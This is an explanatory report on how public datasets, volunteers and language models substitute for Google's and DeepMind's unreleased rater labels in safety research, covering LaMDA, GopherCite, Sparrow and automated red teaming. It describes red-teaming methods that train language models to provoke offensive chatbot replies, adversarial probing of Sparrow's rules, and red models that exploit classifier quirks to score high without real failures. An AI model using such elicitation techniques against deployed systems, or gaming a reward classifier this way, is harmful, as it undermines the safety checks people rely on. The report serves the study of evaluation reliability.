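# Public datasets in place of Google's and DeepMind's rater data in safety research

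## What raters supply to a safety method, and what Google and DeepMind released

Developers make chatbots safer largely by paying people to read and judge what the chatbots write. Researchers call these people raters, annotators or crowdworkers, and call their recorded judgements labels. A developer can train the chatbot directly on the labels, or train a second model on them and use that model to steer or filter the chatbot.

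In 2022 Google and DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet, published four methods that depend on such labels. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google dialogue models that drop a candidate reply when a classifier trained on crowdworkers' safety labels marks it as unsafe. The other three papers are from DeepMind. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes using one language model to write questions that might provoke a chatbot and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presents GopherCite, which was trained on raters' comparisons between answers and backs its own answers with quotations from web pages. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese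 and colleagues, 2022) presents Sparrow, a dialogue agent trained on similar comparisons and on judgements of whether it had broken particular rules.

All four teams explained their methods at length, but the companies seem to have kept most of the ratings they collected in-house. Anyone outside who wanted to rerun a method had to rely on label substitution, which means using labels from a public dataset, volunteers, or another language model instead. When a rerun comes out differently from the original, the new labels are the obvious explanation, but the model could also be the cause, because a group that lacks the original ratings usually lacks the original model too.

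### How a judgement becomes a training signal

The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. A developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. The developer then collects human preferences and uses them to train a reward model, which scores new outputs roughly as the raters would have. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Developers use a reward model because a training run goes through far more responses than people could read.

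In the form that Glaese and colleagues used, the reward model gives each response a single number, r. The predicted chance that a rater prefers response a to response b is

e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b))

Equal scores therefore give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a reward model fitted to comparisons alone can rank two responses but can't show whether either was acceptable. Sparrow's raters could supply that information by marking every option as bad, which pushed the scores of those options below zero.

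The labels have other uses besides reinforcement learning. A developer can fine-tune the model on responses that raters approved, sample many responses and show the user only the highest-scoring one (reranking), or filter responses with a classifier, as Google did for LaMDA.

The same ratings can produce very different results depending on how a team uses them. Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite's reward model on 33,242 rated pairs of answers. Raters then judged whether the system's answers to short factual questions were both plausible and supported by the accompanying quotation. A model fine-tuned on approved answers met both criteria 50.4% of the time on its first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60.9%. Drawing 64 answers from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest gave 80.0%, while the same method with the reinforcement-learning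 model gave 74.8%.

### Preferences, rule violations and probing

A preference label records which of two or more responses a rater judged better, or less harmful. Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom floor. One response suggests hot water and soap, and the other suggests mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas. The rater prefers the first response. The label records only that preference, so it would be the same if the second response had been safe but dull.

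A rule-violation label is a judgement of whether the model broke one stated rule in a given dialogue. For example, one of Sparrow's rules is "Do not offer financial advice". If a user mentions some savings and the chatbot recommends putting all of it into one company's shares, the rater marks the rule as broken. The chatbot may well have followed a rule against insults in the same dialogue, so one dialogue can carry several of these labels, each with a stated reason.

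In adversarial probing, a rater converses with a model to try to make it misbehave. The rater might receive a rule against pretending to be human, chat about childhood, and then ask the model where it grew up. If the model names a town, the rater marks a violation. Probing produces the conversation as well as the rating, so it is harder to replace than ratings of existing text. The usual summary is the violation rate, the share of probing dialogues in which the model broke the rule under test. This rate depends as much on the raters' skill and persistence as on the model, so a lower rate can mean only that the raters gave up sooner.

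### How far raters agree

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which independent raters give the same label to the same item. The plain percentage of matching labels is misleading when one label is much commoner than the other, because two raters who marked nearly everything as harmless would match most of the time without reading anything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

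A value of 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Suppose two raters each mark the same ten dialogues "break" or "follow". They agree on two breaks and six follows and split on the other two dialogues, so observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.2. Expected disagreement is the chance that two marks drawn at random from all twenty would differ. There are 6 breaks and 14 follows among the twenty, so that chance is 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19), or about 0.44. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.44, roughly 0.55.

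If the raters again agree on eight of the ten dialogues but mark all eight "follow", the pooled ratings contain 2 breaks and 18 follows. Expected disagreement falls to about 0.19 and alpha is −0.06, even though the raters still matched on 80% of the dialogues. A low alpha on a rule that the model seldom breaks is therefore weak evidence of careless rating. Real alpha values in this field are not high. Glaese and colleagues report 0.53 when raters judged specific harm rules and 0.37 when they judged the same dialogues against one general harm rule.

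A published agreement figure may also reflect how the raters were selected. Menick and colleagues chose GopherCite's raters by their agreement with the researchers. In the first round, 100 people rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and 24 of those people agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the training data. The screening surely removed some people who had not understood the task, but it also removed anyone who understood it and saw it differently from the researchers. An 85% threshold cannot distinguish between these two groups.

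### What the companies published

The table sets out what an outside group can obtain for each method.

| Method | Source | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Thoppilan and colleagues | The safety objectives; the instructions for rating reply quality | Crowdworkers' safety and quality labels (no release known) |
| Automated red teaming | Perez and colleagues | The prompts and sample questions; the classifier's training labels were already public | The trained classifier (no release known) |
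| GopherCite | Menick and colleagues | Full rater instructions; a screenshot of the rating screen; the make-up and screening of the rater pool; test-set answers with raters' assessments | The rated pairs behind the reward model (no release known) |
| Sparrow | Glaese and colleagues | Rule texts; task screenshots; counts of ratings per rule; 200 transcripts with the authors' own correctness ratings | The preference and rule-violation ratings used in training (apparently unreleased) |

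The red-teaming row differs from the others because an outside group can use the same labels, though it lacks DeepMind's models. Perez and colleagues trained their offensiveness classifier on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a public 2021 dataset of conversations in which people tried to make chatbots say offensive things.

Half of the 200 transcripts released with Sparrow come from Sparrow itself and half from a simpler baseline. In each, a participant asked factual questions without being told to probe the rules, and some of the authors then checked whether the answers were true. The transcripts are not Sparrow's training data, and they could not be used to train a rule classifier.

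Without GopherCite's missing ratings, Sparrow's data is incomplete too. Glaese and colleagues reused 23,412 GopherCite comparisons, nearly a third of all the comparisons used for Sparrow's preference reward models.

With the instructions and rule texts, another group can hire its own raters and repeat the collection. But it cannot compare the new labels with the old ones item by item, which would be the most direct way to find out whether its raters judge differently. GopherCite's test-set assessments allow a small version of that comparison, although Menick and colleagues based their main results on only 115 factual questions and 121 explanatory ones.

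### When the labels can take the blame

A university group might rerun Sparrow's method on public labels and get a chatbot that breaks the rules twice as often. The group could attribute that difference to the labels only if it kept the model, algorithm and evaluation the same. If it also used a smaller model, the model's size could explain the difference just as well.

Hardly any outside rerun can meet this standard when compared with the original paper, because the underlying models (LaMDA itself, DeepMind's Gopher for GopherCite, and Chinchilla for Sparrow) were also in-house. The informative comparisons come from single studies in which one team trains the same model twice, with the same method but two different sets of labels, and has the same judges assess both versions.

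Even a clean comparison of that kind would not show which feature of the labels mattered. One possibility is the makeup of the rater pool. GopherCite's raters were in the UK, had English as a first language and held at least an undergraduate degree, whereas Thoppilan and colleagues sought a demographically diverse group for LaMDA's safety labels. Two such pools could easily disagree about whether a joke is offensive, though they would probably agree on whether a quotation supports a date.

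Instructions are another candidate, and GopherCite is an unusually clear example. Menick and colleagues had raters assess the same answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in two ways. When raters saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether it was plausible and supported, 59.3% passed. When they saw the answer without the quotation, next to reference lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was true and informative, 22.2% passed. One answer was that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, with the company's slogan cited as support. Because the answers were the same, the gap comes from what the raters saw and what the researchers asked them, though the two questions were meant to measure different things.

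Datasets also differ in annotation quality, meaning how carefully people rated and how thoroughly each label was checked. Menick and colleagues started each new task with four easy examples, discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right, and in evaluation took a majority vote over several raters per item. A dataset with one unchecked judgement per item will be noisier even if its raters come from the same pool and read the same instructions. A substitute dataset tends to differ in pool, instructions and quality at once.

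Results can also differ for reasons unrelated to raters, most commonly model size. Menick and colleagues varied the size of the model that wrote the answers but used one reward model for all the reranking, and the larger models did clearly better even though the ratings were the same. Training method also matters, as GopherCite's spread from 50% to 80% shows. In studies that involve probing, so does the target model, because a chatbot that breaks rules easily will have a high violation rate whoever probes it. Even a change of prompt can raise the rate, and Glaese and colleagues used a less safe prompt in one experiment to make violations easier to elicit.

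A red-teaming study that scores replies automatically counts the ones its classifier flags, so changing the classifier or its threshold can change the result even if the chatbot stays the same. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed classifier can raise false alarms or miss whole types of failure. They also found that classifiers that ignored the earlier dialogue, including the public toxicity scorer Perspective API, had poor accuracy on their task.

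In GopherCite's human evaluation, the screened raters who had supplied its training labels also judged its answers to the factual questions, so part of its score may come from matching their particular preferences. Menick and colleagues used new raters for the explanatory questions. If a rerun replaces both the training raters and the judges, researchers cannot tell from the final score how much each change affected it.

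The tests are also small. GopherCite's 80.0% has a 90% confidence interval of about six points either way, so the test could not reliably detect a drop of four or five points from substituting labels.

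## DeepMind's automated red teaming, rerun with public models and a public classifier

Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on BAD, so a rerun of their automated red teaming can use nearly the same labels while changing almost everything else. If the results differ, the first causes to consider are the models and the training.

DeepMind published the method in February 2022. The "red" model that wrote the questions and the chatbot that answered them were both versions of Gopher with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion. It took the question and answer together and estimated the probability that the answer was offensive. Perez and colleagues counted an answer as offensive if that probability was at least 0.5. Raters influenced the count only through the labels used to train the classifier.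 DeepMind later used machine-written probes on Sparrow too.

Perez and colleagues had the red model write questions in four ways. In the simplest, zero-shot, it continued a list of questions to ask someone, and the team collected half a million of them. The few-shot version added earlier questions to the list as examples, favouring those whose answers had scored high. For supervised learning, the team fine-tuned the red model on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive answers. Reinforcement learning then started from the fine-tuned model and rewarded it for high classifier scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Here the classifier is used both to train the red model and to score the results, so a systematic mistake in the labels affects both.

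Zero-shot questions drew offensive answers 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 answers in all. The figure was 7.7% for few-shot questions and 8.7% for supervised learning. Reinforcement learning gave 13.9% with the strongest penalty and 42.3% with the weakest. For comparison, questions that people had written for the public dataset drew offensive answers 11.7% of the time. (Anthropic's human red-team transcripts came out only later that year.)

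### The labels in BAD

Xu, Ju and colleagues collected BAD at Facebook AI Research and describe it in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with a chatbot and tried to goad it into unsafe replies while still talking naturally. After each reply, they marked it as safe or unsafe. If it was unsafe, they also guessed how much of the population would object, from nearly 0% to more than half. Three other annotators then checked the labels, so BAD is more carefully checked than a dataset with one judgement per item. It contains 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 utterances.

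About 40% of the utterances are labeled offensive, but bots wrote only a third of those. Crowdworkers wrote the rest to provoke the bots. A classifier trained on BAD therefore learns what offensive text looks like mostly from human writing, although in red teaming it is used to judge chatbots.

The classifier that Perez and colleagues trained on BAD marked 3.5 times as many of the red model's questions as offensive as it did the chatbot's answers. The human always speaks first in BAD, so the odd-numbered turns are human and contain far more offensive text, and the classifier had learned to mark odd-numbered turns as offensive more often. When the team added "Hello" as a turn before each question, which moved the question to an even-numbered turn, the share of questions marked offensive fell by a factor of 3.5. Another classifier trained on BAD could easily learn the same bias.

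An appendix gives the classifier's F1 score on BAD as 87.5, compared with 80.8 for the classifier that Xu and colleagues trained. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are offensive with the share of offensive items that are flagged. Perez and colleagues cite the higher score as their reason for using their own classifier. But the two classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 84.5% and 85.1%, and it is hard to see how 87.5 can be the F1 score for offensive text.

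BAD's test set has 1,654 safe utterances and 944 offensive ones. A classifier that is wrong on 15.5% of them makes about 403 mistakes. Even if it caught every offensive utterance, its F1 for the offensive class would be

2 × 944 / (2 × 944 + 403) ≈ 0.82

The 87.5 therefore probably describes the safe class. If it does, the same figures imply that the classifier caught about 83% of the offensive utterances and wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe ones. Its F1 for offensive text would then be close to 80, about level with the public classifier, so an outside group would lose very little by using the public one.

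### The New York University rerun

Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, reran the method at New York University, with some guidance from Perez. Their red model was GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model with about 770 million parameters, and their main target was BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Facebook. The classifier came with ParlAI, Facebook's dialogue research software. The classifier's developers had trained it on BAD and on Wikipedia Toxic Comments, an older collection of comments labelled for personal attacks. It appears to be Xu and colleagues' classifier or a close variant.

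The table gives the share of answers that each team's classifier flagged as offensive.

| How the red model was made | Perez and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 1.67% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 14.7% |
| Supervised, on zero-shot questions | 8.7% | 3.71% |
| Reinforcement learning, from the row above | 13.9% to 42.3% | 4.15% |
| Supervised, on few-shot questions | no such run | 42.05% |
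| Reinforcement learning, from the row above | no such run | 68.91% |

With the method both teams used, the rerun reached 4.15%, while the original had passed 40%. The 68.91% that makes the rerun look more successful than the original came from a method DeepMind didn't use. Srivastava and colleagues noticed that few-shot questions worked unusually well for their small models, so they fine-tuned on those questions and started reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

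Srivastava and colleagues concede that their smaller models don't match the original results but write that they "follow similar trends". That is about right for supervised learning on zero-shot questions, which multiplied the zero-shot rate by 2.4 in the original and by 2.2 in the rerun. The other steps look quite different. Few-shot and supervised questions scored about the same for DeepMind (7.7% and 8.7%, which is within sampling error for a few thousand questions per method), but in the rerun few-shot questions scored four times as high as supervised ones. Reinforcement learning was by far DeepMind's most effective method, but in the rerun it added less than half a point to supervised learning and finished far below few-shot prompting, which needs no training.

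The trends also fail to hold when the classifier changes. Srivastava and colleagues scored BlenderBot's answers with a second classifier, which looks for sensitive topics such as politics, drugs and medical advice. It flagged 34.5% of the answers to zero-shot questions, and it flagged a smaller share for reinforcement learning (44.68%) than for supervised learning (51.22%). The higher overall level is unsurprising, because sensitive answers are not necessarily offensive, but the change in order suggests that the small gain from reinforcement learning was specific to the classifier that had supplied the reward.

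BAD's labels are unlikely to explain why the rerun scored lower, because they are mostly the same labels. Other explanations are more likely, such as the choice of chatbot. Srivastava and colleagues put the red model's questions to two other public chatbots while keeping the classifier fixed. The zero-shot rate was 1.2% for one and 3.0% for the other, which had been fine-tuned on Twitter conversations. Changing only the chatbot therefore changed the rate by a factor of 2.5, more than the gap between the original and the rerun.

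The size of the red model seems to matter less, at least down to a point. When Perez and colleagues replaced the 280-billion-parameter question writer with a 7-billion-parameter one, the rates rose slightly, to 4.3% for zero-shot and, at the same setting, 9.8% for few-shot. But GPT-2 large is older and another nine times smaller, so these results don't show how much its size hurt performance.

The reinforcement learning results may also differ because of the training itself. The two teams used different algorithms, and DeepMind's figure tripled when it relaxed the penalty, with no change to the models or labels. The New York group's training did raise the rate from 42% to 69% when it started from the few-shot route. Perhaps the zero-shot route gave it too few successes to build on, but the paper doesn't report how many questions or flagged answers each stage had. It also doesn't report a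 human check of the flagged answers.

Reinforcement learning also produced repetitive output in both projects. With the weakest penalty, 78% of DeepMind's questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. In the rerun, 83% of the lines from a red model trained with reinforcement learning contained the same sexual term, which Srivastava and colleagues trace to the few-shot data. The red model on the zero-shot route seems not to have become repetitive, but it had also barely improved. The algorithm probably caused the repetition, because a method that rewards success and not variety tends to repeat whatever works.

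The choice of word may be due more to the labels. Among DeepMind's zero-shot results, the classifier flagged 46.3% of the answers that contained "invisibility". In one example, the chatbot picks invisibility as a superpower because it is useful for spying on people. Some raters would call that offensive, but many probably would not. If most of the answers behind the 42.3% are like this, the figure depends heavily on what BAD's raters counted as offensive.

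### How classifier errors change the rate

A classifier makes two kinds of error, and their effect on a measured rate is easy to work out. Let p be the true share of offensive answers, meaning the share that careful raters would call offensive. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of offensive answers that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Then

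measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If a hypothetical chatbot gives offensive answers 1.5% of the time, and a classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%, the measured rate is 0.80 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.985, or about 3.2%. That is more than double the true rate, and only about 38% of the flagged answers are offensive. The classifier is right about 98% of the time, but it overestimates the rate because there are so many harmless answers to misclassify.

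A second team testing the same chatbot with a classifier that has the same TPR but an FPR of 0.5% would measure 1.7%, compared with the first team's 3.2%. These rates are not far from the 1.67% and 3.7% that the two real teams reported for zero-shot questions. A difference of one or two percentage points in FPR could account for the whole gap between the real teams' results, even if their chatbots were equally offensive.

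Published accuracy figures can't rule this out. The 15% false positive rate implied by DeepMind's appendix comes from BAD conversations, in which people were deliberately provoking a bot. The rate must be lower for the bland zero-shot questions, because the classifier flagged only 3.7% of all answers to them. Someone would have to read a sample of those answers to measure the actual rate.

False positives matter much less when more of the answers are truly offensive. If 40% are, the two hypothetical classifiers measure 33.2% and 32.3%, so ordinary classifier error can't turn 42.3% into 4.15%.

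This assumes that the false positive rate stays constant, and under reinforcement learning it may not. The red model gets the same reward for any answer the classifier flags, whether the answer is offensive or harmless. If it finds a type of question for which the classifier flags 30% of harmless answers, the measured rate rises to about 31% while the true rate is still 1.5%. Label quality therefore matters most in the experiments that train against the classifier, which also have the most striking results.

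### Changing the labels and keeping the method

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. They argue that red teaming with a ready-made classifier is of limited use, since a developer who has the classifier could just use it to filter the model's output. They instead built their labels from scratch, using text from the model under test, a version of GPT-3, and looked for false statements rather than offensive ones.

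The team paid contractors to label 20,000 of the model's statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. Two people labelled each statement. They agreed on 60.5% of the statements and contradicted each other (one true, one false) on 11.7%. On the rest, one of them chose "neither". The team trained a classifier on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a red model against it.

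They repeated the last step with two other sets of labels. One was CREAK, an existing public dataset of true and false claims. The other came from ChatGPT, which labelled the same 20,000 statements with the same three options.

| Labels behind the classifier | Flagged as false before red teaming | Flagged as false after | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 30% | 74% | Garbled political claims, some resembling misinformation |
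| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text, with no tendency to be untrue |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or code-like nonsense, with no tendency to be untrue |

All three runs succeeded if measured only by the share of text flagged, which was highest with CREAK. But Casper and colleagues read the text and judged that only the run with the contractors' labels had produced anything like false claims. In the other two, the red model had found text that the classifier labeled false but that wasn't really a claim.

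The CREAK run changed several things at once, because CREAK's claims didn't come from GPT-3 and it has no "neither" label for text that makes no claim. The ChatGPT run is the better test of how the choice of labeller affects the labels, because it used the same statements and label options. ChatGPT agreed with the human labels on 54% of the statements, which doesn't look much worse than the 60.5% agreement between two people. But the disagreements were concentrated among the statements that people had labelled false, which was the category that mattered. ChatGPT labelled only about a quarter of these false and half "neither".

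Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem, because the classifier trained on human labels had the worst score but gave the most useful results. On statements held back from training, it recognised only 44% of the common falsehoods. The CREAK classifier recognised 75% of false claims and the ChatGPT one 63%, each measured against its own labels.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. It comes from a handful of training runs, and the researchers judged whether the text was untrue by reading it themselves and by using the classifier trained on the contractors' labels, which is hardly a neutral measure. Independent raters who didn't know which run a text came from would have made the case much stronger. Even without them, though, it is clear that strings of code-like nonsense are not false statements.

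### Do toxicity classifiers agree?

If a red model has merely learned the quirks of one classifier, a different classifier should score the chatbot's answers differently. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) checked this for its own version of the method. The red model's reward came from a public hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model. That classifier's toxicity scores for the chatbot's answers correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with the scores of two other public classifiers, and the team concluded that the red model had not overfitted to one of them.

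A high correlation shows that the classifiers tend to rank answers in the same order, but the team's comparison with GPT-4 suggests that they can still flag very different numbers of answers. For one of the chatbots in the experiments, RoBERTa and GPT-4 labeled the same 23.6% of answers toxic and the same 52.0% not toxic. RoBERTa alone flagged another 20.9%, and GPT-4 alone flagged 3.6%. In total, RoBERTa flagged 44.5% of the answers and GPT-4 flagged 27.2%. GPT-4 didn't flag nearly half of the answers that RoBERTa labeled toxic.

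Hong and colleagues describe the two as highly similar and cite an F1 score of 0.81. Here too, the published score seems to be for the wrong class. Calculated from the percentages above, F1 is 0.81 for "not toxic" and about 0.66 for "toxic", the class a red-teaming study counts. GPT-4's judgments of toxicity aren't definitive either, and its prompt defined toxicity very broadly, including anything impolite or scary. That definition should have made GPT-4 flag more answers, so it can't explain why GPT-4 flagged fewer.

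Hong and colleagues also tested a chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which had gone through extensive safety training and which Meta had reported as giving essentially no toxic answers. Using the same toxicity classifier as Meta, they found 196 questions whose answers it flagged. But the answers they quote are courteous and confused. One contains a thank-you to the user and the claim that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient. The classifier gave it a 98.7% probability of being toxic. Another, which contains the claim that dogs and cats cannot live in the same house, scored 91%.

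Sixteen people from the team and its circle also tried to get toxic answers from Llama 2, and none of their 100 attempts scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that automated red teaming finds failures that people overlook. The printed examples support a less favourable explanation: the red model was trained to get high scores, while the people were trying to get toxic answers. A claim that cats are not sentient, for example, may have scored high because it resembles dehumanising statements in the classifier's training data, though this is speculation.

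### Language models as judges

Much recent red-teaming research uses a general language model as the judge instead of a purpose-built classifier. It often studies jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. These studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge labels successful. The labels are synthetic, and a team can replace the model that serves in place of human raters by changing one line of code.

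The success rate depends heavily on that line. In *TrailBlazer* (2026), one method's success rate against the same model is 89.7% when GPT-4o judges the answers and 52.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash does. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that several judges' verdicts on individual answers were only moderately correlated, and it warns against treating any one judge's success rate as the truth.

Model rankings depend less on the choice of judge than absolute scores do. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares a simple keyword rule with a language-model judge on 38,947 judgements across 79 models. The keyword rule was more permissive, but the two put the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be an identical order). Rankings are still not fully reliable. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports three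 judges' results for the same twelve test conditions. GPT-4o matched the main judge's classification in 8 of the 11 conditions available for comparison, and the paper bases its main claims only on the main judge's results.

If the same holds for older classifiers, a change of judge can easily produce a gap like the one between 3.7% and 1.67%. The New York rerun also ranked the methods in a different order, which is harder to attribute to the judge and probably reflects the models or the training. The 79-model comparison does not cover red models trained against their own judge, and rankings may be less stable for those models.

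The same classifier can judge the same answer very differently depending on the request shown with it. In *SoK* (2025), a survey and evaluation of attacks and defences, researchers ran the HarmBench judge, a widely used classifier of harmful output, twice on the same saved answers, once with the original harmful request and once with the disguised version that the model had received. The share judged harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. Perez and colleagues and the New York group both gave their classifiers the question along with the answer, so their results are comparable in this respect. A rerun that gave the classifier only the answer could produce a very different rate, even with the same labels and chatbot.

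## Sparrow's rule-violation labels and how they were collected

Sparrow, which DeepMind presented in September 2022, depended on people at almost every stage, whereas automated red teaming needs them only to label the classifier's training data. People wrote the conversations meant to make Sparrow misbehave, judged whether it had, and chose between its possible replies. A group that wants to rebuild Sparrow has to replace all of this data.

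Sparrow started as Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, with a hand-written prompt that showed how a good assistant talks. It answers factual questions and can search Google and quote from the results. The prompted model often repeated itself or claimed to have a body, and Glaese and colleagues wrote some of their rules after seeing it fail. It seldom produced harmful language unprovoked, so they drew the harm rules from research on harmful language and then looked for cases where the model broke them. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), DeepMind's announcement, calls the rules preliminary and notes that the research covered only English.

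### The probing task

Of the 23 rules in the final list, 22 are specific. The team added the other, a general rule against harmful statements, for an experiment. Each rule is short and makes sense on its own, because a rater worked on a different one in each dialogue.

Each rater saw a rule, such as "Do not make assumptions about the user", and was told to pick a topic on which Sparrow might break it, hold a reasonable conversation, and try to steer Sparrow into breaking it. The same rater then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule, choosing from five options: definitely break, probably break, unsure, probably follow or definitely follow. The team merged the first two into "break" and the last two into "follow", and discarded the "unsure" ratings.

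Merging the verdicts hides some borderline cases. In one published dialogue, a user with a sore eye tries to get a diagnosis. Sparrow first replies that it isn't a doctor, then lists common causes and the symptoms of an eye infection. When the user reports several of those symptoms, Sparrow says that it could be an infection and the user should see a doctor. Under the rule, the model must not give medical advice, but it may answer general questions about medicine and should suggest a doctor. The rater chose "probably break", which counts as a full violation. In their caption, Glaese and colleagues present the dialogue as an example of Sparrow avoiding a diagnosis.

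The rater in that case had also just spent several turns trying to get the rule broken. Such a rater may be more willing to count a partial success as a violation, or may notice one more readily than a stranger would. DeepMind had other people re-rate dialogues for one experiment, but its normal protocol used the prober's own judgment as the label.

The team collected 14,576 probing dialogues and rated each against one or more rules. They trained the rule model on 27,522 ratings, including some from ordinary conversations. The table groups these ratings by type of rule. Its last column is an estimate based on each rule's published violation rate.

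| Type of rule | Rules | Ratings | Violations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as human (feelings, body, relationships, life history) | 4 | 11,904 | 4,070 |
| Misinformation and advice | 7 | 7,564 | 1,510 |
| Helpfulness (staying on topic, not repeating itself) | 4 | 3,589 | 880 |
| Stereotypes, hate and harassment | 7 | 3,510 | 450 |
| General harm | 1 | 955 | 210 |

The rule against claiming feelings or emotions has 4,302 ratings, and raters marked 41% of them as violations. The rule against sexual aggression has 284 ratings, of which 13%, or about 37, are violations, before the team set aside 30% of its dialogues for testing. The seven rules on stereotypes, hate and harassment together have about a quarter as many violations as the feelings rule.

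These rates aren't a fair measure of which rules were easiest to break, because raters were probing different versions of the model. DeepMind repeatedly had raters probe the model and then retrained it on the new data. It turned to the more harmful rules later, when it may already have been harder to get the model to break a rule.

### Protecting the raters

The harmful rules also have fewer ratings because DeepMind capped the number of examples for each kind of harm and the number of times a rater could see certain kinds. It raised the caps only if raters didn't report ill effects. Raters could skip a rule or a task without penalty.

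After each task that involved a harm rule, raters received a survey on whether the language had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without harmful language. They reported a worse effect in 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%) for probing and 13 of 209 (6.2%) for rating other people's dialogues. The rate may be higher for dialogue rating because raters have to read a dialogue before deciding to skip it, whereas probers see only the rule.

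Glaese and colleagues were surprised that the numbers were so low, since 62.3% of raters in an earlier toxicity study had said the work affected them more negatively than other language tasks did. They suggest that mixing harmful rules with mild ones and letting people skip tasks may have helped, though they didn't test this.

The precautions probably affected the labels as well. If people skipped the rules they found most upsetting, the ratings for those rules came only from the people who didn't. Some probers also felt uneasy about playing a bigot. One wrote, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said", and the team changed the instructions to make clear that it didn't take such remarks as the rater's real views. Probers who worried about this before the change may well have held back. Another group could collect far more data on these rules by taking fewer precautions with its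 raters, and its labels would then differ from DeepMind's even if both groups' raters judged the same way.

### Who the raters were

DeepMind recruited its raters through an online crowdwork platform and, as for GopherCite, required them to live in the UK, speak English as a first language and have at least an undergraduate degree. About a third had a postgraduate degree. The pool was 54% female, 81% white and 84% heterosexual, and the largest age group was 25 to 34. This mostly white group of graduates judged whether Sparrow broke its rules, including one against microaggressions, meaning subtle expressions of bias against historically marginalised groups.

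Each rater first completed five to ten practice tasks written by the researchers, seeing the correct answer and an explanation after each. For rating rule violations and choosing between replies, the team also wrote test items that anyone who understood the task should get right, and kept data only from raters who answered at least 75% of them correctly. The team screened probers, who produced the probing dialogues and gave their own verdicts on them, with only a few simple questions about the instructions.

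This screening is milder than GopherCite's 85% agreement test. It tests raters on clear cases, so it should keep a rater who understands the rule on microaggressions but applies it more strictly than the researchers would.

### How the ratings trained Sparrow

The rule reward model is a version of Chinchilla fine-tuned to answer yes or no when given a dialogue, the text of one rule and the question of whether Sparrow followed it. The probabilities of the two answers give an estimate of how likely Sparrow is to have broken the rule. One model handles every rule, so plentiful ratings on one rule can help it judge a similar rule that has few. Because the input includes the rule's wording, a language model can attempt the same judgement without any training on rater labels.

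The data for the preference reward model came from a separate task. Raters saw an unfinished dialogue and picked the best of several possible next turns. There were usually four options, two of which quoted a search result, so the choices also taught the model when to search. Raters also judged whether each quoted passage supported its reply. The model wrote options for the user's turns as well, and raters chose between those in the same way.

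DeepMind trained on 73,273 comparisons, including those it reused from GopherCite. Each GopherCite comparison has only two answers, both with quotations, so a model can't learn from it when to answer without one. The team split every comparison into pairs, matching the chosen reply with each rejected one, so a four-way choice gives three pairs and a GopherCite choice gives one. GopherCite therefore supplies about a third of the comparisons but only about a sixth of the pairs. An outside group that lacked only GopherCite's ratings might lose less than its one-third share of comparisons suggests.

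When Sparrow replies to a user, it drafts eight answers, four of them with search results, and shows the one with the highest combined score:

score = P × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

P is the estimated probability that raters would prefer the answer to one with an average preference score, and each q is the estimated probability that the answer follows one of the n rules. The second part of the formula is the geometric mean of the q values.

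Because the formula takes a mean over many rules, a single violation lowers the score surprisingly little. If all 23 rules are in the formula, a safe answer with a P of 0.5 and a 98% chance of following each rule scores 0.49. A second answer has the same chances on 22 rules but is 95% likely to break the last one. Its geometric mean is about 0.86, so it beats the safe answer if its P is above 0.57. A fairly small advantage in the preference model can outweigh a near-certain violation, so anyone who replaces the preference labels may change the violation rate even if they leave the rule labels unchanged.

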